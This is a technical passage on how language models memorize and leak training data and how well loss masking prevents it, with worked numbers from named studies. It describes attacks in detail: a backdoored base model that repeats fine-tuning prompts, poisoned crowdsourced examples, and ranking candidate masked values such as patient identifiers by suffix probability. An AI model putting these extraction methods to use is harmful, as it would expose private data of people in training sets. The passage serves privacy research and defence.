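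A secret whose tokens are all masked is harder to find with beam search. There are no targets inside the secret to confirm a partial guess, so the search has to keep the correct value among its candidates until it reaches the text that follows. If 4417 ranks 5,000th among the possible codes after "Call Ana at", a search with 30 beams will drop it before reaching "before noon". Trying every code would avoid this problem, so a failed beam search doesn't show that a fully masked code is safe.

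Hans and colleagues also tested whether a membership inference attack could tell the repeated Wikipedia passages from others that the model had not trained on. One attack used the model's loss on the passage. The other, called zlib after a compression program, also accounted for how easily the passage could be compressed, since repetitive text has a low loss even if the model did not train on it. The table gives the share of training passages that each attack identified when it wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the others. The last column is a calculation that assumes the hash masks each token independently.

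| $k$ | Tokens masked | Identified by loss | Identified by zlib | Chance that an eight-token secret has no masked token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 3.45% | 69.5% | 4% |
| 4 | 25% | 8.45% | 88.5% | 10% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 54.55% | 95.75% | 34% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 92.2% | 99.35% | 78% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 94% |
| No mask | 0% | 97.6% | 99.75% | 100% |

Masking a quarter or a third of the tokens seems to hide most passages from an attack that uses only the loss, but the zlib attack still finds most of them. Hans and colleagues warn against trusting goldfish loss to prevent membership inference, and they do not claim that their models will never reproduce training data.

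### Long passages and short secrets

How well goldfish loss protects a text depends on how many masked tokens the model has to guess. A 256-token passage at $k = 4$ has about 64. Suppose the model guesses each of them correctly with probability 0.7 and reproduces all the others perfectly. The probability of a full copy is

$$0.7^{64} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-10}$$

For very predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, the model might guess each masked token correctly with probability 0.95, and its chance of guessing all of them would be about 4%. Hans and colleagues suggest masking more of the tokens in predictable text such as computer code.

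An eight-token secret at $k = 4$ has two masked tokens on average. With the same probability of 0.7 per guess, the model produces the whole secret about half the time:

$$0.7^2 = 0.49$$

Random digits are harder to guess than ordinary words, but if the two masked tokens are single digits, an attacker who has extracted the rest has only 100 combinations to try. As the table shows, about one in ten eight-token secrets has no masked tokens at $k = 4$, so the model is trained on the whole secret.

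The hash also protects a short secret poorly when it appears in different contexts. With $h = 13$, the mask on each token of an eight-token phone number depends partly on the words before the number. If one email says "call me on" and another says "my new number is", the hash will usually mask different digits in each. At $k = 4$, the chance that a particular digit is masked in all five of five such emails is $(1/4)^5$, or about 1 in 1,000, so the model would almost certainly train on every digit in at least one of them. A developer who wants to protect phone numbers should mask all of their tokens, as Kosireddy and Lucas did with the signature, rather than rely on goldfish loss.

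### Near-duplicates

Long passages have a similar problem when copies differ slightly, such as when two websites publish the same article with small edits. Changing one token changes the hash at each of the next $h$ positions, so the two copies can have different masks there. After that, the masks agree until the next difference. Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing details such as hyphens and spaces before computing the hash, but this doesn't help when the words differ.

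In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured how much a model learns about a text from slightly different copies. They generated 100 sequences of 100 tokens each and inserted ten copies of each sequence in a book. One copy was the original, and in the other nine they replaced between 1 and 32 tokens, choosing the positions separately for each copy. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books with the ordinary loss and ran a membership inference attack on the original sequences.

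The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a sequence from the training data above one that was not there. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 when all ten copies were identical, 0.87 when four tokens differed in each, and 0.68 when 32 did. A single copy gave only 0.59, so the model was evidently combining what it learned from the different versions.

These results make the concern more serious, but they don't show how often a goldfish model leaks near-duplicates, because the models had no loss mask and the test measured membership, not extraction. If each copy has four replaced tokens spread evenly over 100, then with $h = 13$ the edits affect the hash at about half the positions. At $k = 4$, a token masked in the original would then be a training target in roughly four out of ten edited copies. If a goldfish model combines those copies, as the models Shilov and colleagues tested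 did, it can learn tokens the mask was supposed to withhold.

Removing duplicates before training only partly solves this. Many developers remove exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, but Shilov and colleagues found that replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a 100-token sequence was enough to avoid removal. In The Pile, a widely used training dataset, almost 30% of the repeated sequences they examined also had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four replaced tokens.

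### Goldfish loss in larger models

Hans and colleagues left open how well their method would work in much larger models, which tend to memorize more. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares goldfish and ordinary training in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using books from Project Gutenberg. The mask used $k = 50$ and $h = 50$ and covered only 2% of the tokens, far fewer than before. The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a book and used Rouge-L to compare its next 500 tokens with the original. Rouge-L is based on the longest sequence of words common to both texts, allowing gaps, and equals 1 for a perfect copy.

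After 128 exposures to a text, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most of the test sequences, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The goldfish models did about as well as the ordinary models on standard tests of ability.

*Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers used the same settings throughout pretraining. Goldfish loss masked about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens. The developers planted Gutenberg texts in the data to test for copying afterward. The models' Rouge-L scores on these texts were about 0.18, the level expected without memorization. In smaller-scale tests with 8-billion-parameter models, scores rose slightly for the texts repeated most often.

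Goldfish loss can therefore prevent long copies in a model with 70 billion parameters, even when very few tokens are masked. But a low score over 500 tokens may hide a shorter copy. A model that reproduced the first 50 tokens exactly and then wrote unrelated text with an overlap of 0.18 would score only about 0.26, well within the range that *Positional Fragility in LLMs* reports for the goldfish models (below 0.4). The Apertus scores leave less room for such copies, though an average can still hide a few.

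Short texts also often contain no masked tokens. At $k = 50$, this is true of about 36% of 50-token stretches and about 85% of eight-token secrets. More and colleagues used 50-token continuations in their main tests, so a similar test of the Apertus models would include many continuations with no masked tokens. A wider hash window also makes near-duplicates a bigger problem. With $h = 50$ and a token replaced about every 25 positions, almost every position after the first replacement gets a new hash. Each copy then has a nearly independent mask that covers only 2% of its tokens, so over ten copies the model would train on every token many times.

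### Guiding the search with a second model

*LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) describes an attack called membership decoding. Like beam search, it looks for text that greedy decoding narrowly misses. Chen and Shokri tested it on ordinary models, mainly the Pythia family, and not on models trained with loss masking.

They first measured how close the models came to exact copying. For each of 7,000 training texts from seven sources, they counted how many of the last ten tokens were not the model's first choice when it was given the correct text up to that point. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the count was zero in 10.5% of the texts, one in 8.2%, and two in 10.6%. A test based on greedy decoding would count only the first group as memorized, though the model may need just one or two corrections to reproduce the endings in the other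 two groups.

Membership decoding tries to make those corrections by comparing the target model with a much smaller reference model, which has probably memorized less. At each step it considers the target model's 20 most likely tokens. If $p$ is the probability that the target model gives a token and $r$ is the probability from the reference model, the attack chooses the token with the highest value of

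$$\frac{2p}{1.5\,r + 0.5}$$

Suppose the target model gives a common word a probability of 0.5 and a rarer word 0.3, while the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.01. The common word scores 0.71 and the rarer one 1.17, so the attack picks the rarer word. The target model gives this word a much higher probability than the reference model does, which suggests that it appeared at that point in the training text.

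On the same model, the attack recovered all ten tokens in 9.1% of the texts where greedy decoding gets one token wrong, and in 0.2% of those where it gets two wrong. But the attack sometimes replaces correct tokens with wrong ones. It recovered only 87% of the texts that greedy decoding gets completely right, so an attacker would do best to run both. Chen and Shokri also tried beam search with four beams and ordinary sampling with ten samples per text, and neither did significantly better than membership decoding.

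It is unclear how well this would work against a loss mask. The attack depends on training having raised the probability of the correct token, which a masked token's own loss never does. At a masked position, the two models may differ only because the target model is larger or has seen a near-duplicate, in which case the score is weak evidence about the masked token. Membership decoding also fixes each token before generating the next, so it ignores the text after the mask, which beam search uses as evidence. An attacker could combine the two methods by using the reference model's probabilities to score whole continuations in a beam search. At a masked token, the search would keep several options and use the later targets to choose between them.

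## Recovering the masked prompts of instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning usually masks the whole prompt and computes the loss only on the response, an approach called response-only loss. Every prediction that counts toward the loss has the prompt in its context, so response-only loss never meets the condition under which masking gives complete protection.

Some developers may think they are masking prompts when they are not. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that TRL, Hugging Face's popular training library, applied the loss to all tokens by default in the version they used. A developer who kept that default trained the model to write users' prompts as well as the answers.

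### How a prompt can get past the mask

Responses often repeat parts of the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in an email that contains "Call Ana at 4417" and asks for the grammar to be corrected. A good response is the same email with a few words changed, and the model is trained to predict every token of it, including the number. Translations and summaries also tend to carry over names and numbers, and answers to mathematics problems often begin by restating the problem. In a longer conversation, the assistant may quote something the user wrote several turns earlier. The loss mask covers none of these copies, but a developer can find many of them by searching each response for strings that also occur earlier in the conversation.

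The prompt may also have been in the pretraining data. Many training questions come from public exercises, and if these appeared in pretraining, the model was trained to predict them. Masking them during fine-tuning does not undo this. Fine-tuning can also make a model produce text that it memorized earlier but did not previously output. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The articles came from OpenAI's earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data. So even if a model produces a masked prompt only after fine-tuning on it, the text may have come from pretraining.

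### A backdoor in the base model

Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who publishes an open model with a hidden function. Before release, the attacker trains the model to respond to a special instruction by repeating a user prompt from its training data that starts with a given word. A company then fine-tunes the model on its own data and offers it to the public. When the attacker sends the special instruction to the company's model, it tends to repeat the company's prompts instead of the attacker's.

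When the loss covered all tokens, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private prompts word for word. Zhang and colleagues explain that training on the prompts teaches the model to predict them in the user's turn, which a customer can't make it write, and that the backdoor lets the attacker use that knowledge from the assistant's turn. To check this, they compared the model's distributions over the words following "Please" in each turn. The two distributions were much closer with the backdoor (a KL divergence of 0.11, where zero means identical) than without it (0.61).

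If this explanation is right, a mask should defeat the attack by leaving the backdoor with little to reach. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using 5,000 examples from a general instruction dataset called Dolly. They scored each output by how much of its beginning matched a training prompt. If $p$ is the matching beginning, $x$ the training prompt and $r$ the output, the match ratio is

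$$\frac{2|p|}{|x| + |r|}$$

where the bars denote length. They also used BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each opening word they drew ten outputs.

| Model | Match ratio, mean | Match ratio, best of ten | BLEU, mean | BLEU, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor, loss on all tokens | 13.4% | 27.4% | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| Backdoor, loss on all tokens | 29.8% | 63.5% | 24.5 | 58.1 |
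| Backdoor, prompts masked | 5.2% | 14.3% | 0.9 | 4.0 |

The masked model scored lower than even the model without a backdoor. Some of its 5.2% match ratio comes from the opening word, which the attacker's instruction supplies. If the prompt and the output are each 20 tokens long and share only their first token, the match ratio is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't memorize fully masked prompts, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. They tested one model on one dataset, and their match ratio drops to almost nothing if the output paraphrases a prompt from the first word. They also don't report a score for the backdoored model before it trained on Dolly, so the private data may not have contributed anything to the 5.2%.

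Still, the mask worked far better than their other defences. Training for more passes made extraction easier. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of each example, cut the mean match ratio from 50.9% to about 1% in a test on mathematics problems. But it also cut the model's accuracy on those problems from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Huerta-Enochian's results suggest that masking prompts usually harms task performance far less.

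### Poisoned contributions to the training data

Furukawa and Oprea's attacker contributes a small share of a company's crowdsourced training data and afterward sees only the model's replies. The attacker doesn't control the base model or know which one the company uses, and tries to recover as many of the other contributors' questions as possible.

The attacker's poisoned examples look harmless. Each one pairs a request for a question on some topic with a question on that topic as the response. The attacker hopes the model will learn to answer such requests with questions from its training data, including those that other people contributed. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried caught only 39% of the poisoned examples.

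In the main experiments, they added 100 poisoned examples to 5,040 ordinary ones and trained the model for three passes. They asked the model for questions on about 400 topics in mathematics and programming, drawing an average of 100 outputs per topic. They counted a training question as extracted near-verbatim if at least one output reached a similarity of 75% or 80%, depending on the dataset, by edit distance. They counted it as extracted semantically if an output had a similar meaning, measured by comparing the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for the two texts.

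They tested the mask with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two datasets, OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) and AceReason (mathematics and programming). The BLEU rows below show the score of each topic's highest-scoring output, averaged over topics.

| Measure | Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | All tokens | All tokens, poisoned | Responses only | Responses only, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
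| Near-verbatim | Qwen, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.19% | 1.70% |
| | Llama, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 2.31% | 2.77% | 0.93% | 1.07% |
| | Qwen, AceReason | 0.34% | 1.19% | 1.28% | 0.61% | 0.38% |
| | Llama, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.90% | 6.07% | 0.61% | 0.77% |
| Semantic | Qwen, OpenMathInstruct | 1.28% | 2.73% | 7.25% | 1.80% | 2.94% |
| | Llama, OpenMathInstruct | 0.24% | 4.15% | 5.26% | 1.21% | 1.62% |
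| | Qwen, AceReason | 0.55% | 2.33% | 4.33% | 1.03% | 1.28% |
| | Llama, AceReason | 0.00% | 3.79% | 10.1% | 1.88% | 2.89% |
| Best BLEU | Qwen, OpenMathInstruct | 31.0 | 43.7 | 70.8 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| | Llama, OpenMathInstruct | 34.0 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| | Qwen, AceReason | 22.0 | 30.5 | 41.7 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| | Llama, AceReason | 20.3 | 52.0 | 62.9 | 22.8 | 41.7 |

Masking lowered all of these measures compared with training on all tokens. But some outputs matched training questions even before fine-tuning, so it is fairer to compare the increases over that starting level. Without poisoning, masking reduced the increase in near-verbatim extraction by about half for Qwen on OpenMathInstruct and by about 70% for the other three pairs. With poisoning, it reduced the increase by between 71% and 96%.

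Poisoning had much less effect on near-verbatim extraction when the prompts were masked. For Qwen on OpenMathInstruct, it raised the extraction rate by 4.64 percentage points with the loss on all tokens and by 0.51 points with response-only loss. Zhang and colleagues' explanation predicts this, since the poisoned examples can only help extract questions that the model has learned.

Some effects under masking are too small to trust. The increase for Llama on OpenMathInstruct, from 0.93% to 1.07%, amounts to about seven of the roughly 5,000 training questions, and a second training run might reverse it. For Qwen on AceReason, poisoning lowered near-verbatim extraction to 0.38%, almost the level before fine-tuning. The semantic and best BLEU scores rose in all four pairs, so poisoning probably made the masked models' outputs more like the training questions. But the average BLEU of the ten best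 outputs per topic fell in both Qwen pairs, from 28.8 to 26.5 and from 17.1 to 15.7.

The response-only loss does not mask the questions in the poisoned examples, because they are part of the response. The model therefore trains directly on writing questions in the style of the dataset. In this experiment the attacker's questions came from the same datasets as everyone else's, which makes them especially good examples of that style. The result for Llama on AceReason suggests that this training on style matters a great deal. Under masking, poisoning made the outputs much more like the dataset, raising the best BLEU score from 22.8 to 41.7, but near-verbatim extraction of its questions rose only from 0.61% to 0.77%.

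All these rates also depend on how many outputs the attacker draws. Without a mask, drawing ten times as many outputs raised near-verbatim extraction for Qwen on OpenMathInstruct from 6.48% to 19.31%. Furukawa and Oprea tested the masked models only with the smaller number, so an attacker who drew more outputs would probably find more matches than the table shows. A model that had never trained on the questions would also produce some of these additional matches.

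### Exact and semantic matches

How much text an attack appears to extract depends heavily on the definition of a match. Most studies that allow small differences use edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The similarity is then

$$1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Edit distance can miss obvious copies. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, describe a model that reproduced a question about a bank loan almost word for word. The similarity by edit distance was only 0.43 because the training record also contained five answer options and a worked solution, whereas their embedding model gave the pair 0.97. They estimate that edit distance undercounted the extracted data by at least a factor of ten over a large set of outputs.

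Semantic matching can make the opposite mistake. In another example from Barbero and colleagues, the model wrote a problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall and had a brother. The closest training record was about an Emily who was 55 inches tall and had a sister. The pair scored 0.95, their threshold for memorization. This threshold seems reasonable if the concern is a competitor copying a valuable training set, since a problem with different numbers is just as useful for training. But it is a poor test of whether a model has leaked a private number.

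Edit distance isn't strict enough for private numbers either. "Call Ana at 4417 before noon" has 28 characters, so an output with all four digits wrong still has a similarity of $1 - 4/28 \approx 0.86$. This is above both thresholds in Furukawa and Oprea's study, even though the output reveals nothing about the number. Their rates therefore measure the leakage of whole questions, not of the names or numbers inside them. For those, a tester has to check the protected value separately and require an exact match.

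### Extraction with the chat template

A chat model's training data has a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Anyone running an open model can give it just the marker that opens the user's turn and let it continue. The model then writes a user's question and often an answer. Barbero and colleagues used this method to study what open models retain from the later stages of training. The method doesn't work directly on most commercial services, because they add the markers themselves.

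Their first target was OLMo 2 13B, a model whose developers published its training data. They generated a million outputs and compared each with the 939,000 examples from the supervised fine-tuning stage. Many outputs were very close in meaning to a training example, though edit distance flagged almost none of them. In a smaller test, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 when they supplied the template and 0.857 when they supplied only a marker for the start of a text. Scores are high even without the template because nearly always at least one of the 939,000 examples is on a similar subject.

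Barbero and colleagues conclude that models can memorize prompts even when training masks them. Their OLMo 2 result is not evidence for this until somebody confirms from the training code that its developers masked the prompts, since the researchers say only that developers usually do. Even if the prompts were masked, a high score may be due partly to the answer, which was a training target, because the researchers compared questions and answers together. Earlier training data may also explain part of the result, since they found that the model was much more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones appeared in that data.

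The second target gives more direct evidence. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a version of Qwen2.5 whose developers trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers, and the training program raises the probability of the tokens in answers that earn an above-average reward. The objective adds up terms only for the tokens of the answer:

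$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|O|} f\big(p(O_t \mid Q, O_1, \ldots, O_{t-1})\big)\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $O$ is the model's answer, and $f$ is the rule that turns each token's probability into a contribution based on the reward. No term trains the model to produce $Q$, so the question tokens are effectively masked.

Barbero and colleagues gave the model the standard text that came before each problem in training and sampled 100,000 outputs. Some contained training questions word for word, including one that asks for the quotient of two polynomials. Many training questions were also more probable than in the original Qwen model. Some rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, high enough for an attacker to expect one copy in 100,000 outputs.

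It is less clear that the model learned these questions from masked text. In the paper's example, the answer begins by restating the whole division problem, including the polynomials. If the model wrote similar correct answers during training, it was rewarded for producing the question's tokens. The researchers also don't report how the probability of comparable questions outside the training set changed. Thousands of updates on mathematics problems in one format might make all such problems more probable in that format.

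Barbero and colleagues offer a possible mechanism, which they call speculation. Suppose one small update raises the probability of the answer $A$ to a question $Q$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of the question changes by

$$\Delta \log P(Q) \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(Q)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the question becomes more probable. This could easily happen when the answer uses many of the same words as the question.

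A positive product still doesn't mean that the model has learned this question in particular. Let $Q'$ be a question that differs from $Q$ only in the protected value, such as Ana's message with 4418 in place of 4417. What helps an attacker is a change in the probability of one relative to the other:

$$\Delta \log \frac{P(Q)}{P(Q')} \approx \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log P(A \mid Q) \cdot \big(\nabla_\theta \log P(Q) - \nabla_\theta \log P(Q')\big)$$

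If the update makes both messages more probable by the same factor, this is zero and the attacker learns nothing about which number is right. An answer that repeats 4417 would probably make it positive. If the answer never mentions the number, its sign is hard to predict.

### What could explain the remaining matches

In Furukawa and Oprea's experiment, near-verbatim extraction from Qwen on OpenMathInstruct rose from 0.51% before fine-tuning to 1.19% after fine-tuning with masked prompts, a difference of about 34 questions. This difference has at least four possible explanations, and each would need a different experiment to test.

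| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The responses repeat the questions | Retrain with the repeated passages in the responses masked too | Extraction falls |
| The model has learned to write similar questions | Compare the same outputs with an equal number of questions kept out of training | These questions are matched about as often |
| The model had memorized the questions before fine-tuning | Retrain with newly written questions | The increase disappears |
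| The model learned from the questions as context | Plant random values in the prompts and make sure no response repeats them | The planted values become more probable than other random values |

Comparing the outputs with held-out questions is the easiest of these experiments because it requires no new training. Furukawa and Oprea used held-out data to decide how long to train, but they don't report how often the outputs matched its questions. If that rate were also about 1.19%, there would be no reason to think that the masked questions had leaked. The held-out questions should be no more closely related to the training questions than the training questions are to each other, because near-duplicates could make the comparison misleading.

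Their results on a third dataset, Finance Alpaca, show how closely a model can match questions without training on them. The questions average 12 tokens, compared with 64 in OpenMathInstruct and 170 in AceReason. Even before fine-tuning, the models' best BLEU scores on Finance Alpaca were between 41.0 and 56.0, higher than on either of the other datasets. Furukawa and Oprea suggest that short general questions are easier to invent, or that the models had already seen similar ones.

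Earlier memorization is harder to rule out. Even if the extraction rate is low before fine-tuning, fine-tuning can make a model output text it had already memorized. One of the near-verbatim extractions from Llama was a programming exercise about suggesting product names as a customer types, with most of the original wording and the first worked example reproduced. Exercises like this circulate widely, so Llama may have learned it in pretraining, even though none of its outputs matched an AceReason question before fine-tuning.

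The effect of poisoning needs a separate control. A tester could train one model on the poisoned examples together with the other contributors' masked questions, and another on the poisoned examples alone. If both models' outputs matched those masked questions equally often, the poisoned examples would have taught the first model to write similar questions without exposing anything it had learned from the masked ones.

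Of the four experiments, only planting random values directly tests whether a masked prompt leaks through its role as context. A random code has no style to imitate and could have appeared in pretraining only by coincidence. The tester also doesn't have to decide what counts as a match, because they know the exact code and can compare its probability with those of codes the model never saw.

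## Ranking candidate values with the model's own probabilities

Even if a model never writes a masked value, an attacker can insert candidate values into the text and rank them by how well the model predicts what follows. This exploits the tokens after the value, which the mask leaves in the loss.

### Working backwards from the text that follows

Write $v$ for a candidate value, and call the text before it the prefix and the text after it the suffix. By Bayes' rule,

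$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}, \text{suffix}) \;\propto\; p(v \mid \text{prefix}) \times p(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, v)$$

The mask removes direct training only from $p(v \mid \text{prefix})$. Training on the suffix can still raise the suffix's probability more after the true value than after other candidates. The attacker computes this probability in the same direction as training, from value to suffix, so the attack doesn't require the model to predict the value from the suffix, which it never learned to do.

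Suppose a clinic's training record contains a masked patient identifier followed by a diagnosis, and an attacker has a list of 100 equally likely identifiers. After the true identifier, the model gives the recorded diagnosis a probability of 0.6. After each of the other 99, it gives 0.01. The probability that the true identifier is the right one rises from 1% to about 38%:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.38$$

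If the record also contains a second, independent clue of equal strength, such as the date of an operation, the probability rises to about 97%:

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 99 \times 0.01^2} \approx 0.97$$

The model may still be no more likely to write this identifier than any of the others, so a tester who only sampled text would find nothing.

The second clue helps only if the diagnosis doesn't already predict it. If every patient with this diagnosis goes to the same ward, the ward is about equally likely after every identifier and adds nothing. Other patients with the same diagnosis also weaken the evidence. If the model had trained on three of them and gave the diagnosis a probability of 0.6 after their identifiers too, each of the four patients would have a probability of about 18%.

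The 38% figure applies to which patient has the diagnosis, since its calculation treats each of the other 99 as having a real 1% chance of having it. If the attacker only wants to know which identifier appeared in the training record, the evidence may be stronger, because little besides training would explain why one identifier gives 0.6 when all the others give 0.01.

A stray unmasked copy of a value makes ranking easier by raising that value's probability. If it raised the true identifier from 1% to 10%, the diagnosis alone would then raise it to about 87%. *Surprise Masking* (2026) uses a model's likelihoods to choose what to mask. It notes that two methods can mask the same share of private tokens and still differ in extraction risk, because one may leave every occurrence of a particular value exposed.

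### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker needs a list of candidate values that includes the true one, enough of the surrounding text to recreate the context, and the model's probability for a suffix of their choosing. With a chat model, the first two may be easy to supply, because the masked text is the prompt and any customer can write a prompt.

A service that returns only text slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. In the example, the attacker could send a prompt with each of the 100 identifiers ten times and count how often the reply gave the known diagnosis. The true identifier would produce it about six times in ten, and each of the others about once in 100. By accepting only an identifier that produced it at least three times, the attacker would single out the right one about 98% of the time, using 1,000 requests in total.

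In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a related method on models fine-tuned without a mask. They gave the model the beginning of a training example, generated several continuations, and ranked them with a membership inference score. With 20 continuations per example, they extracted more than half of the fine-tuning data after three passes of training. This would work poorly on a fully masked four-digit code, since 20 random guesses would include the right one only 0.2% of the time, so the attacker would have to supply the candidates.

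The score in *Pandora's White-Box* is still useful here. It divides the fine-tuned model's loss on a text by the loss of the base model, which has not trained on that text, and it identified fine-tuning data almost perfectly. An attacker ranking candidates could make a similar comparison on the suffix alone:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, v)}{p_{\text{base}}(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, v)}$$

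Comparing with the base model corrects for candidates that fit well even without fine-tuning, as comparing with the reference model does in membership decoding. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the suffix a probability of 0.03 after "Maria" and 0.025 after "Ana", while the base model gives 0.02 and 0.005. Fine-tuning multiplied the probability by 5 for Ana but only 1.5 for Maria, so Ana ranks higher even though her probability under the fine-tuned model is slightly lower.

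A longer list requires more requests and stronger evidence. The table assumes that each clue is as strong as in the example and that the attacker can make five million requests a day.

| Candidates | Time to try all of them | One clue | Two clues | Three clues | Four clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 seconds | 38% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 minutes | 0.6% | 26% | 96% | over 99.9% |
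| 1,000,000 | 5 hours | 0.006% | 0.4% | 18% | 93% |

This approach is impractical for very long numbers. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) estimated that scoring all $10^{16}$ possible credit card numbers would take 4,100 years on one ordinary GPU. They also developed a faster search that builds values one token at a time and always extends the most probable partial value. It found a nine-digit number among a billion possibilities in about 100,000 queries.

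Like beam search, this method has little information to use when every token of the value is masked. An attacker might do better by looking for nearly correct values. Carlini and colleagues found that, in an ordinarily trained model, the most probable wrong numbers were slight variations on the right one. If nearly correct values also made the suffix after a masked value more probable, the attacker could improve a guess one digit at a time, but this has not been tested.

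### Canaries and exposure

Carlini and colleagues measure how well a model has memorized secrets by planting canaries in its training data. A canary is a random value in a fixed sentence, such as "The random number is 281265017". The tester picks the value at random, so any advantage the model gives in guessing it must come from training.

After training, the tester scores the same sentence with every value that could have been chosen. The canary's rank is its place in the list, starting from the most probable. Its exposure is

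$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible values. Apart from a constant, this is the number of times the model halves the guesses an attacker needs. Among 10,000 codes, the top-ranked code has an exposure of 13.3 bits, the 100th has 6.6, and the last has 0.

Even without memorization, about half of all canaries would have an exposure of at least 1 bit, and one in eight would reach 3 bits, so a single moderately high value is weak evidence of memorization.

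Even a top-ranked secret may not appear in ordinary output. In Carlini and colleagues' example, the canary ranked first and began with 2, but the model gave 0 the highest probability as the opening digit.

Scoring a billion candidates is feasible for a small model but not for a large one, so Carlini and colleagues also estimate exposure from a sample. They fit a smooth curve to the scores of randomly chosen values and use it to estimate how many values would score better than the canary. The curve matched the scores closely in their test, but a tester who ranks masked values by their suffixes would have to recheck the fit.

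For a masked value, it matters which tokens go into the score. The original definition uses the whole sentence, whose log-probability is

$$\log p(\text{prefix}) + \log p(v \mid \text{prefix}) + \log p(\text{suffix} \mid \text{prefix}, v)$$

The prefix is the same for every candidate, so ranking whole sentences is equivalent to ranking by Bayes' rule. Scoring only the value's own tokens drops the last term. Suppose the true identifier in the earlier example ranks 50th of 100 by its own probability but first when the score includes the diagnosis. Its exposure is 1 bit under the first score and 6.6 bits under the second. A tester who saw only the lower figure would conclude that the model had learned nothing, although an attacker who included the diagnosis could find the identifier on the first guess.

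Scoring the whole sentence can also hide a leak. A model may give 1234 a thousand times the probability of 4417 because 1234 is a familiar sequence, and that difference could outweigh the evidence from the suffix. An attacker who knows that the codes were random would ignore each code's own probability and rank by the suffix alone.

A canary at the end of a sentence has no suffix to score. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, with canaries that had a suffix. Each had one or three random words with two known words on either side. Even canaries inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, well short of what extraction would require. The developers did not mask these canaries, but the same format would suit a test of masking.

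### A masked identifier that predicts the diagnosis

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuned models memorize sensitive text and how to prevent it. Two of their three main datasets include private details in prompts that don't count toward the loss.

In MedCase, each prompt contains a real clinical case and an invented patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, and the model is trained only on the diagnosis. After training, the researchers removed the case and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. APEX uses invented job applications, and the model learns to fill in each applicant's email address, phone number and postal address. The researchers then removed the application, leaving only the name and application number. The third dataset consists of student essays, in which every token is a target.

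To measure memorization, they split the records randomly in half and trained a model on each half in the same way. The model trained on the other half serves as the reference. If a sensitive passage has $n$ tokens, its target reference advantage (TRA) is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t} \big[\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big]$$

Both models can learn what a diagnosis usually looks like, so the effect of that knowledge cancels out in the TRA. For a one-token diagnosis with a probability of 0.6 in the target model and 0.01 in the reference model, the TRA is $\ln(0.6/0.01) = \ln 60 \approx 4.1$.

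They compared TRA with three scores that an attacker could compute from the released model alone:

| Score | Calculation | Second model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Geometric mean of the probabilities of the sensitive tokens | No |
| loss++ | How far each token's log-probability is from the average the model expects at that position, in standard deviations | No |
| Exposure | Rank among up to 64 values of the same type, for a maximum of 6 bits | No |
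| TRA | Average difference in log-probability from the reference model | Yes |

Each score can be misleading. When a model becomes nearly certain of a memorized token, its loss++ falls toward zero and looks like the score of any easy token. TRA misses a secret that appears in both halves of the data, because both models learn it. Carlini and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to find secrets by removing sentences on which two models disagreed.

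For each score, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues computed the AUC for telling sensitive passages in the training data from others, and rescaled it so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation:

$$\text{nAUC} = 2\,\big|\text{AUC} - 0.5\big|$$

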